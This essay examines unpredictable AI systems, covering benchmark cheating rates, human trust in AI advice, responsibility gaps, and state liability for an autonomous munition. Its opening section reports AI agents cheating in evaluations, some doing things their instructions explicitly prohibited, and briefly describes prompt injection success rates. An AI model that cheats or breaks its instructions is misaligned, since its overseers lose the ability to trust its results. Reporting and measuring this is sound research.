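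In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a user who knows one agent can infer little about how often another will cheat.

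The developer's name is not a reliable guide either. Gray Swan also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Two other Google models did best. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

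Even the low cheating rates are not negligible. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that agents have many opportunities to cheat in an ordinary day's work. If an agent had 20 independent opportunities a day and cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent, it would cheat at least once on about 15 per cent of days. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, it would do so on about 57 per cent of days.

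The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In some of these tests, models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated computer system along a set route. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested tried to get around the rules, some by doing things the instructions explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent. The much lower figure for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect real progress, but it comes from a different test.

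### Predicting where a system will succeed

Uneven performance would be less of a problem if users knew which tasks to give a system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about what a language model can do. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

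For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, they often generalised as they would about a person. For instance, after Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a figure in economics, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one puzzle about a football team but failed another with almost the same wording.

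Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to imitate people's revisions and used it to compare expectations with the actual answers of eight models, all now old. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, and the weakest model scored 0.466. They also scored the models for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of a correct answer. On this measure GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, but the best score was only 0.392. It is therefore safer to conclude only that GPT-4 lost its advantage when mistakes counted more heavily.

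A more capable system can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the stronger model may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three types of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

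The survey showed people only one answer before they revised their estimate, whereas real users see many. But more experience may not quickly correct users' estimates. In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities relative to their own. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

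One reason may be that people expect a machine to behave as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), researchers asked people to predict the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is the model's actual average choice, the average predictions fell between 0.08 and 0.20. For example, if people chose 40 on average and the model chose 60, the average prediction would be between about 42 and 44.

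People can be much better at predicting how long a task will take them alone than with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 99 seconds unaided, and they took 94. With AI, they expected 43 seconds and took 86. Part of this error concerns their own behaviour, such as the time they spent instructing the AI, but a user has to predict the combined result. Practice did not help, and participants who had used AI in an earlier phase believed more strongly that it saved time.

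### Relying on a system's advice

A user who cannot predict a system's errors may still catch them by checking its output. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject a machine's advice when they should follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

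Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

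People relied more on AI as their knowledge, familiarity and experience with it increased, but only up to a point, after which they relied on it less. Allowing for other differences, participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Information about testing mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

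Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was meant to be correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Among these trials, when the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for other differences.

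The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the comparison group, drawn from the public, made almost no distinction. This suggests that some users respond to information about a system's limits. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be responsible, but the experiment cannot show this because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for the difference in skill.

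Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, by the researchers' count. This probably overstates their aversion to advice because, judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include cases where the advice confirmed a correct first answer.

People may watch a more reliable system less closely and so be less prepared when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

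### What carries over to weapons and vehicles

The figures for AI agents apply most directly to software agents and to any military system that uses a language model to plan or advise. They do not apply to weapons or vehicles in general. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Hägele and colleagues tested a missile or a car, and many of the agents' problems come from following instructions in ordinary language. A weapon with fixed, hand-written rules will usually respond the same way to identical sensor data, so it is unpredictable mainly because its surroundings never repeat exactly. A self-driving car's network may also respond consistently when the same recording is replayed, yet behave differently on two trips along the same street.

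The experiments on people carry over somewhat better, because weapons also have human users. Identifying aircraft under time pressure resembles part of an air-defence crew's job. But participants looked at still pictures, were in no danger, and formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the computer's classification in front of them. The experiments also tested only how people respond to advice, right or wrong, so they could not show whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. That is probably the greater danger for someone supervising a self-driving car.

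In the radar case, the user has to predict what the munition will do before she launches it, rather than decide whether to accept advice. This is closer to what Vafa and colleagues asked of their participants. But their questions were about text, and people may not misjudge a radar-hunting missile in the same way or to the same degree.

The methods of measurement are easier to transfer than the results. Suppose the munition's 100 test engagements consisted of 20 arrangements of radars, with five runs of each. If all five errors occurred in the same arrangement, the munition would score 1 for consistency, and its developer could tell users which arrangement to avoid. If one error occurred in each of five arrangements, the score would be 0.84, and the developer could not give that warning. The error rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so a user who knew only that figure could not tell whether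 the errors were concentrated in one arrangement.

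## If nobody could foresee the particular failure, is anyone to blame?

In the radar case, the user did not want to hit a hospital and could not have predicted that the munition would target the radar on the hospital's roof. People are usually excused for harm they neither intended nor could have foreseen. Some philosophers therefore argue that nobody is to blame for certain harms autonomous systems cause.

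### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the result. If a flaw makes the machine do something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

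Machines that keep learning while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The lift learns by trial and error, so it must make some mistakes to improve. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this mistake, and no operator gave a command that caused it.

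In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can depart from anything they intended. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. Sparrow argues that punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

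The two arguments can be combined as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. Some autonomous systems cause harms that no person could control or foresee to that extent.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for those harms.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
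6. So it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons that cause such harms.

Only Sparrow argues for the last two steps. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but objects to weapons for which this would be normal. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, and wants a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

Premise 3 is the least disputed, at least for existing machines, though The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold an AI agent accountable, or else someone associated with it, because an agent may keep running after its owner has died or hidden behind shell companies.

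*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) accepts premise 3 but calls the gap a mirage. It argues that because a machine can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But a storm can't bear responsibility either, and it doesn't follow that some person is to blame for the damage. One would still have to show that somebody did something wrong, such as failing to check the system's output when they had a duty to.

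### How specific must foresight be?

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how one describes the harm. Suppose the attacking side launches 40 munitions over the city, each with the test range's 5 per cent error rate. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the city has 200 civilian radars and a wrong strike is equally likely to hit any of them, the chance that a given launch will destroy the one on the hospital is one in 4,000.

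Wrong strikes become more foreseeable further up the chain from user to developer. If 40 users launch one munition each, every one of them can truthfully say that a wrong strike was unlikely. The officer who planned all 40 launches cannot say the same, and a developer who has sold thousands of munitions can be practically certain that some will hit the wrong thing.

If blame required foresight of the exact event, hardly anyone would be to blame for an accident. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit or where, and nobody thinks this excuses him. But almost everything is foreseeable if described generally enough. Anyone who drives for 50 years can expect to be in a collision, and that doesn't make it their fault.

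The law usually requires that the defendant could foresee at least the type of harm that occurred, but not the particular failure. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), this is true even of the strict liability torts of common-law countries, which require no fault. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog teaches itself to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the galloping, but anyone who makes or buys a robot that moves around a home can foresee that it might knock a child over.

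A reasonable test is whether the person could foresee enough to have a reason to act differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly makes legal responsibility depend on foreseeable risks and on the precautions people took against them. In the radar case, if the user knew that the munition sometimes picks civilian radars and that the city was full of them, she had a reason to look for another weapon or target, even if she did not know about the hospital. Knowing only that all weapons sometimes fail would not have given her that reason.

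Matthias anticipates and rejects an appeal to statistics. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he writes, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that an error rate does not identify a culprit. But blame has never required harm to be certain, or even likely. We blame people for driving drunk, even though a drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone.

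Erdélyi and Erdélyi point out a limit to judging foresight by type of harm. Some systems behave in ways that arise only from the interaction of their parts, and this behavior could cause types of harm that nobody had thought of. The problem is smaller for a loitering munition, which can do little except fly, crash and explode, so its user can list the main types of harm in advance. A software agent that can send messages, move money and change code could do harm in many more ways, and any such list would probably be incomplete.

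### When the city differs from the test range

The figure of 87 per cent assumes that the munition makes errors as often over the city as it did on the range. Suppose instead that it errs only when a certain kind of harbour radar is within reach, and then half the time. If such a radar was within reach in 10 of the 100 test engagements, the expected number of errors is five, which is what the testers saw. The munition would err in about 20 of the 40 engagements in a port full of these radars, and in none over an inland city without them. The testers' 5 per cent error rate depends on conditions at the range as well as on the munition, so the user can learn very little from it about how often the munition would err in either city.

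The assumption of independence matters just as much. Imagine that one city in 20 contains a signal that every copy of the munition misreads every time, and that the munition never errs anywhere else. Its error rate across all cities is still 5 per cent, but for a user attacking a single city, the chance of at least one error in 40 launches is 5 per cent instead of 87 per cent. If the first munition errs, the other 39 will too, so a user who learned of the first error during the attack could then foresee the rest and would have strong reason to stop.

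A user who has only the overall error rate can still see that a port differs from a test range and that she does not know the error rate in the port. Defenders of the gap can say that this awareness is too vague to count as foreseeing anything. Their opponents reply that she should not have launched a weapon when she knew so little about what it would do.

### Is using an unpredictable system itself the fault?

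Miller (2025) defends this reply, which attacks premise 2. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm that results when they deploy a weapon they know, or should know, has unpredictable and potentially terrible effects. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who cannot control whether the weapon does a particular harm still controls the risk of it, and that this is enough control for responsibility.

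The reply works well when the user knew about the unpredictability and had an alternative. Suppose the user in the radar case had read that the munition confuses harbour radars with military ones, and could have waited a day for a piloted aircraft. If she launched it anyway, she chose to take the risk, and her not knowing where the munition would land makes little difference to whether she is to blame.

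Sparrow concedes much of this. If autonomy meant only that a weapon's actions are hard to predict, he writes, using one would be like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gave the order would remain responsible for shells that landed off target. He thinks this is true of existing autonomous weapons. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine really chooses its own targets, so that its orders influence but don't determine what it does. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear responsibility for them. A child assassin might be more reliable than a bomb, so on this view the difficulty comes from the child's capacity to choose and would remain even if the child were fairly predictable.

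Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers may help his opponents more than it helps him. Most people think a commander who sends children into battle is greatly to blame, partly because of what armed children might do. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use children under 15 to take part in hostilities. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for using the children, and that blame for each killing is a separate matter. The same distinction weakens his opponents' reply when the weapon is a machine, because blaming a commander for using it would not settle who is to blame for each killing.

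AI agents that break explicit instructions are probably the closest that machines come today to acting independently of their users. But developers and testers publish how often some of these agents do this, so a user who has seen the figures knows the risk, much as an artillery officer knows how far shells stray.

#### Users who were misinformed

The user's manual might instead have given the 5 per cent figure but left out the harbour radars. If the developer knew about the confusion, most of the blame passes to them. Both Matthias and Sparrow allow for this. Matthias says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though not for the particular failure. Sparrow says that responsibility passes to the buyers once the manufacturer has made a limitation clear.

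Blame is harder to assign when nobody concealed anything. Scherer imagines a weapon that has been used in several wars without a legal violation. An officer in Sana'a orders it to attack enemy sniper nests, as he has ordered similar weapons to do before. It fires on a house that resembles sniper nests from an earlier war in the Caucasus, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that the house was a poor place for snipers, because glare from a nearby glass building reduced visibility when patrols usually passed.

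On Miller's view, the officer is responsible if he *should* have known that the weapon might fail in a new city. Perhaps he should at least have asked what it had learned elsewhere, but a long record without incident is one of the best reasons for trusting a machine. If the officer made reasonable enquiries and the developer tested the weapon with reasonable care, neither seems to be at fault, and premise 2 stands.

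#### Risks worth taking

Sometimes the user knows about the risk and is right to take it. Suppose the only other way to destroy the air defences was to shell them, and experience showed that shelling would hit a civilian building in 15 attacks out of 100. If the munition really had an error rate of 5 per cent in the city, and its errors did no more harm than those from shelling, it would have been the more careful choice. People in the hospital would still have died, but it would be odd to blame the user for picking the safer weapon.

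Miller gives examples of what could make an unpredictable weapon acceptable. The weapon might have a small warhead and a short range, and its operators might stop it from learning during a mission. Civilians might have left the area long before, as in some trench warfare. He also suggests, with more doubt, that the country might be fighting for its existence.

Whether a reasonable risk that turns out badly leaves a responsibility gap depends partly on how "gap" is defined. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If this counts as a gap, so does a patient's death from a rare complication after careful surgery. The gap is troubling only if someone *ought* to be to blame, as Sparrow's premise 5 requires in war. The premise has some force there,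 because the dead did not choose to run the risk and their enemies imposed it. But applied consistently, it would also count against any ordinary weapon whose civilian victims mostly died in accidents that nobody could have prevented.

#### Blame for the risk and blame for the deaths

Two users might carelessly launch identical munitions over the same city with the same information. One munition might destroy an air-defence radar and kill nobody, while the other hits the hospital and kills people. If blame depends only on the risk someone takes, the two users are equally to blame, because they made the same choice. But many people would blame the second user for the deaths as well as for the careless launch.

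Philosophers call it moral luck when blame depends on outcomes a person couldn't control, and the problem applies equally to careless drivers. The law often punishes the same conduct more severely if it happens to cause harm. In England, causing death by dangerous driving carries a much heavier maximum penalty than dangerous driving alone. The problem is more serious in war, because it is disputed whether knowingly taking an unjustified risk is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may therefore deserve blame without being guilty of a crime for the deaths it causes.

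### Responsibility without foresight

Another way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1, as Kiener does in *AI and Responsibility* for a form of responsibility he calls answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child. The driver could not have foreseen the accident and does not deserve blame. But he would wrong the child's parents if he shrugged and drove on, because he owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took care and the accident happened anyway.

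Kiener holds that people are answerable if they caused or contributed to a type of harm they had a duty to guard against. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces too much responsibility, since it is impractical to make everyone answer and arbitrary to pick out a few.

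A defender of the gap can accept all this and still insist that nobody is to *blame*. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame once people were answering properly for what they had done, unless their answers revealed a fault. One possible reason is psychological. Oimann and Tollon report John Danaher's argument that people have an innate desire to punish someone for serious harm, and that machines will increasingly leave them with no suitable target, which he calls a retribution gap. Steven Kraaijeveld objects that such a desire is poor evidence that anyone deserves punishment, which seems right. But the desire could cause trouble, for instance if the public demanded a conviction and a junior operator was the easiest person to convict.

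Requiring more people to answer for a failure would help investigators learn who knew about the system's faults, even if it did not settle who was to blame. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people in several parts of the armed forces knew that the system misclassified aircraft or that its identification equipment often failed. An inquiry that questions only the crew may never find out what others knew.

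#### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody is responsible to begin with, perhaps someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, where a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so.

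Agreeing in advance to take the blame for an autonomous system's actions does not make a general blameworthy. If it did, an army could hire someone just to take the blame. Consent does partly answer Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish officers for acts they did not control, since a general who signed willingly has less reason to complain. Having to sign also gives the general a strong reason to ask for the test results first. A general who doesn't ask is at fault for that, regardless of the signature. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore more useful for preventing harm than for assigning blame afterward.

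### One problem or several?

Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for several problems. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci with identifying four types of gap. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, means nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability means the people involved cannot explain their actions to others, or even to themselves. A gap in public accountability means citizens cannot get an explanation from an official body. A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to carry it out.

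The hospital strike could involve some of these gaps without the others. The user might be plainly to blame, leaving no culpability gap, while the army kept the test results secret and the victims' families never learned why the munition targeted that roof. If the user were blameless, publishing the results would help the families but would not make the user guilty.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, one for cases where it is hard to find out who is to blame and one for cases where control is in the wrong hands. In practice, many apparent gaps may be of the first kind, since someone may be to blame even if investigators cannot identify them.

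Much of this problem may also predate autonomous systems. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that philosophers discuss such gaps in governments, companies and other groups as well as in new technologies. A committee can produce something like a gap without any machine. Suppose three officials will approve a weapon only if it is both safe and useful. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but useless, and the third thinks it is useful but unsafe. If they vote on the weapon as a whole, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each requirement separately, safety and usefulness both pass by two to one, and the committee approves a weapon that most of its members oppose. When the weapon later kills civilians, each member can blame the other two. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure for decisions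 like this can avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call the fragmentation of responsibility only if it lets a single person decide everything.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the AI gap always comes down to an older problem. Either many people each contribute a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or a group acts as a single agent and should be responsible as one. This fits the Patriot shootdowns well but Scherer's example less well, because the difficulty there is that everyone may have behaved properly, however many people were involved. AI agents may also make the old problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that when many agents interact to produce a result, the problem of many hands arises among the machines as well as among the users and developers who each lack full control.

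Oimann and Tollon trace the deadlock to an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, it depends on facts about a person, such as how much they controlled and knew, and those facts determine whether other people's reactions are right or wrong. On the other view, which goes back to Peter Strawson's work in 1962, being responsible means being someone others can fittingly resent, thank or call to account. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found that all those who believe in a responsibility gap, including Sparrow, take the first view. Those who take the second deny that there is a gap, because practices of holding people responsible can adapt to new machines. New facts about machines will not settle this disagreement, although they can settle whether a particular user knew enough to be at fault.

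Believing that there is a responsibility gap could also help to create one. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical danger to be that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. An officer who expects to be excused for anything the weapon does has little reason to ask how it performed in tests, and may then honestly say that the failure surprised them. Victims can be compensated even if philosophers still disagree about blame. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for victims whose claims would fail in court because the harm was unforeseeable. In war, the victims' state may have a claim against the state that launched the weapon, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises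 no unique problems for such claims.

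## Is a state responsible for harm that nobody intended or foresaw?

A state can be responsible for a wrong even if nobody who acted for it deserves blame. The International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 2001) require only that an act be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Article 12 defines a breach as an act that does not conform to what the obligation requires. A state that has promised a result is in breach if the result doesn't come about, however hard its officials tried, but a state that has promised only to take care is in breach only if they were careless.

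In the radar case, it is fairly easy to show that the strike on the hospital was the attacking state's act, but much harder to say whether it broke a rule.

### Whose act is the strike?

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is an act of the state. Article 7 adds that this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it was acting in its official capacity. If the user in the radar case had orders to keep the munition away from the port and launched it there anyway, the launch would still be the attacking state's act. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by issuing strict orders and blaming whoever broke them.

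The law of war has its own version of this rule. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reports that some commentators would apply this even to acts soldiers commit in a private capacity, because it is often unclear in war whether a soldier is acting privately or officially.

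All these rules concern the conduct of persons, and a munition is not a person. One might therefore argue that the launch was the state's act but the choice of the hospital was the machine's. Gaeta discusses a theory by Berenice Boutin that takes this worry seriously. In Gaeta's account, Boutin holds that attribution requires human conduct that causes the breach, and looks for that conduct in four kinds of system:

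- If an operator directly controls the system, the operator's conduct provides the link.
- If the system runs by itself and the operator can only abort an attack, the link is the decision of the commanders or politicians who authorised its use and set its limits.
- If the system only makes recommendations, but the operator can hardly judge them, the link is again the decision to adopt it.
- If a future system acted so independently that its link to any human decision was too weak, Boutin suggests treating the machine as something that acts under the state's direction or control. Article 8 provides for this when a state directs private persons.

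Boutin thus attributes the strike to the state in all four cases. Gaeta agrees with the result but thinks the fourth case needs no special treatment. If the decision to field a weapon is a close enough cause in the second and third cases, it is hard to see why the fourth would be different.

Gaeta also denies that attribution depends on causation. The Commission based its rules on reports by the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, who argued that a state has no body and so never physically does anything. The law must therefore treat certain people's acts as the state's, and it does so because those people are performing the state's functions. Launching a weapon in a war is clearly one of these functions, whatever the weapon does next. Gaeta's account is simpler and fits the text better, since Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons". It also removes an excuse that Gaeta worries states might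 otherwise use, that a prohibited attack was the work of software nobody could explain or predict.

Pacholska likewise treats the commander's decision to use the weapon as the act of the state, but suggests a different approach for future weapons that could change their own rules of operation. Such a weapon might malfunction even after passing its legal review and when used in conditions just like those of its tests. Pacholska thinks it would be unfair for the commander to face military justice for this, and proposes treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state. It would be simpler for the state to accept responsibility without punishing the commander. It could do so because, as Pacholska also says, holding the state responsible doesn't require proof that the commander was culpable.

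The conduct of people outside the armed forces is harder to attribute to a state. If a private company trained the munition to recognise radars, the company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The state is still responsible for its decision to use the munition.

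If a second state supplied the munition, its responsibility would depend largely on what it knew. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another to commit a wrongful act only if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances". According to Bo and colleagues, some lawyers read this as requiring an intention to facilitate the wrong, though others disagree. On either view, a supplier that had no idea the munition would hit hospitals would not be responsible under this article.

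### Where foresight re-enters

Whether the attacking state breached an obligation depends on IHL. Four rules on attacks are relevant, and foresight plays a different part in each.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | The part foresight plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on attacking civilians | Forbids making civilians or civilian objects the object of attack | Disputed |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, or that use a weapon which cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires | The user must know enough about the weapon to direct it and limit its effects |
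| Proportionality | Forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated | The test is about expectations before the attack |
| Precautions | Requires all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be protected | What is feasible depends partly on what people know or could find out |

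#### Proportionality

An attack breaches the proportionality rule only if excessive civilian harm was to be expected, however much harm it actually causes. Suppose the attacking side launches 40 munitions at the port and each wrong strike kills three civilians on average. At the test range's error rate of 5 per cent, there would be two wrong strikes and six deaths on average. But if the munition errs half the time when harbour radars are within reach, there would be 20 wrong strikes and 60 deaths. Destroying the city's air defences might justify an expected six deaths but not 60, so the state's responsibility depends on which figure its officers should have used.

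Many lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. If nobody on the attacking side could have known about the harbour radars, the lower figure was the right one to use. The case is harder if the army's testers knew about the problem and the user did not. Bo and colleagues describe two views of who must make the judgements that IHL requires. Under the first, a single person, such as the commander, must make them all, and under the second, people along the chain of command make them together. The second view suits state responsibility better, because the state is a single legal person even if its knowledge is scattered among offices. The state could then be in breach because its testers failed to pass on what they knew, even though the user judged sensibly with the facts she had.

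The user assesses the attack before launch, but the munition may circle for hours while ships and people move around the port, and it is unsettled how far in advance the assessment can be made. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to this kind of harm. The rule concerns "incidental" harm, which usually means harm to people near a military target, but here the munition targeted a civilian object. One could call the hospital deaths incidental to the attack on the air defences as a whole, but a lawyer for the attacking state might well contest that.

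#### Indiscriminate attacks

The ban on indiscriminate attacks probably gives the victims' state its best argument. That state would have to show that the user sent a weapon into a city full of military and civilian radars when the weapon could not reliably tell them apart. It would not have to show that anyone foresaw the strike on the hospital.

Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether it should be judged against human performance. International humanitarian law does not set a maximum error rate or specify how much users must understand about a weapon's technology, but they must be able to foresee its likely effects well enough to limit them.

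Whether the weapon is lawful depends heavily on where it is used. Gaeta cites William Boothby's point that even a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military objects would not be indiscriminate by nature if it were intended for use only where and when civilian objects are known to be absent. By that reasoning, the munition could be lawful over a remote air base but unlawful over the port.

The attacking state could reply that it directed the munition at specific military objectives, namely the city's air-defence radars. This is more convincing if its intelligence had located several of them in a small area and the user confined the munition to that area. If the user sent it to search the whole city for anything that resembled a military radar, she specified a type of object but no particular one.

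### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Under Protocol I, civilians and civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack". The munition hit a hospital, which is a civilian object, but it may not have broken this rule, because lawyers disagree about whether an army can make something the object of attack by mistake.

On an objective reading, only the true status of the target matters. Supporters of this reading point out that the protocol separately lists grave breaches, the most serious violations, and requires that they be committed wilfully. The basic ban has no such word, which suggests that the drafters left it out deliberately. On a subjective reading, "object" implies an aim, so a soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian building for a barracks has not made a civilian object the target of the attack. Gaeta holds that an honest and reasonable mistake does not affect whether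 a state has violated the ban. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that such a mistake is not a violation.

Pacholska cites two rulings that link the principle of distinction to intention. In 2005 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two countries set up after their war of 1998 to 2000, considered damage from Eritrean shelling and found no evidence of "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the High Court in London, in a case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, described the principle as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also taken positions that treat intention as part of the rule.

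Pacholska concedes that this support is modest. The claims commission gave deliberate targeting and indiscriminate attacks as examples of unlawful conduct. It was not deciding the legal consequences when an army aims at a building it has misidentified. The High Court was reviewing export licences, and its remark was arguably not necessary to its decision.

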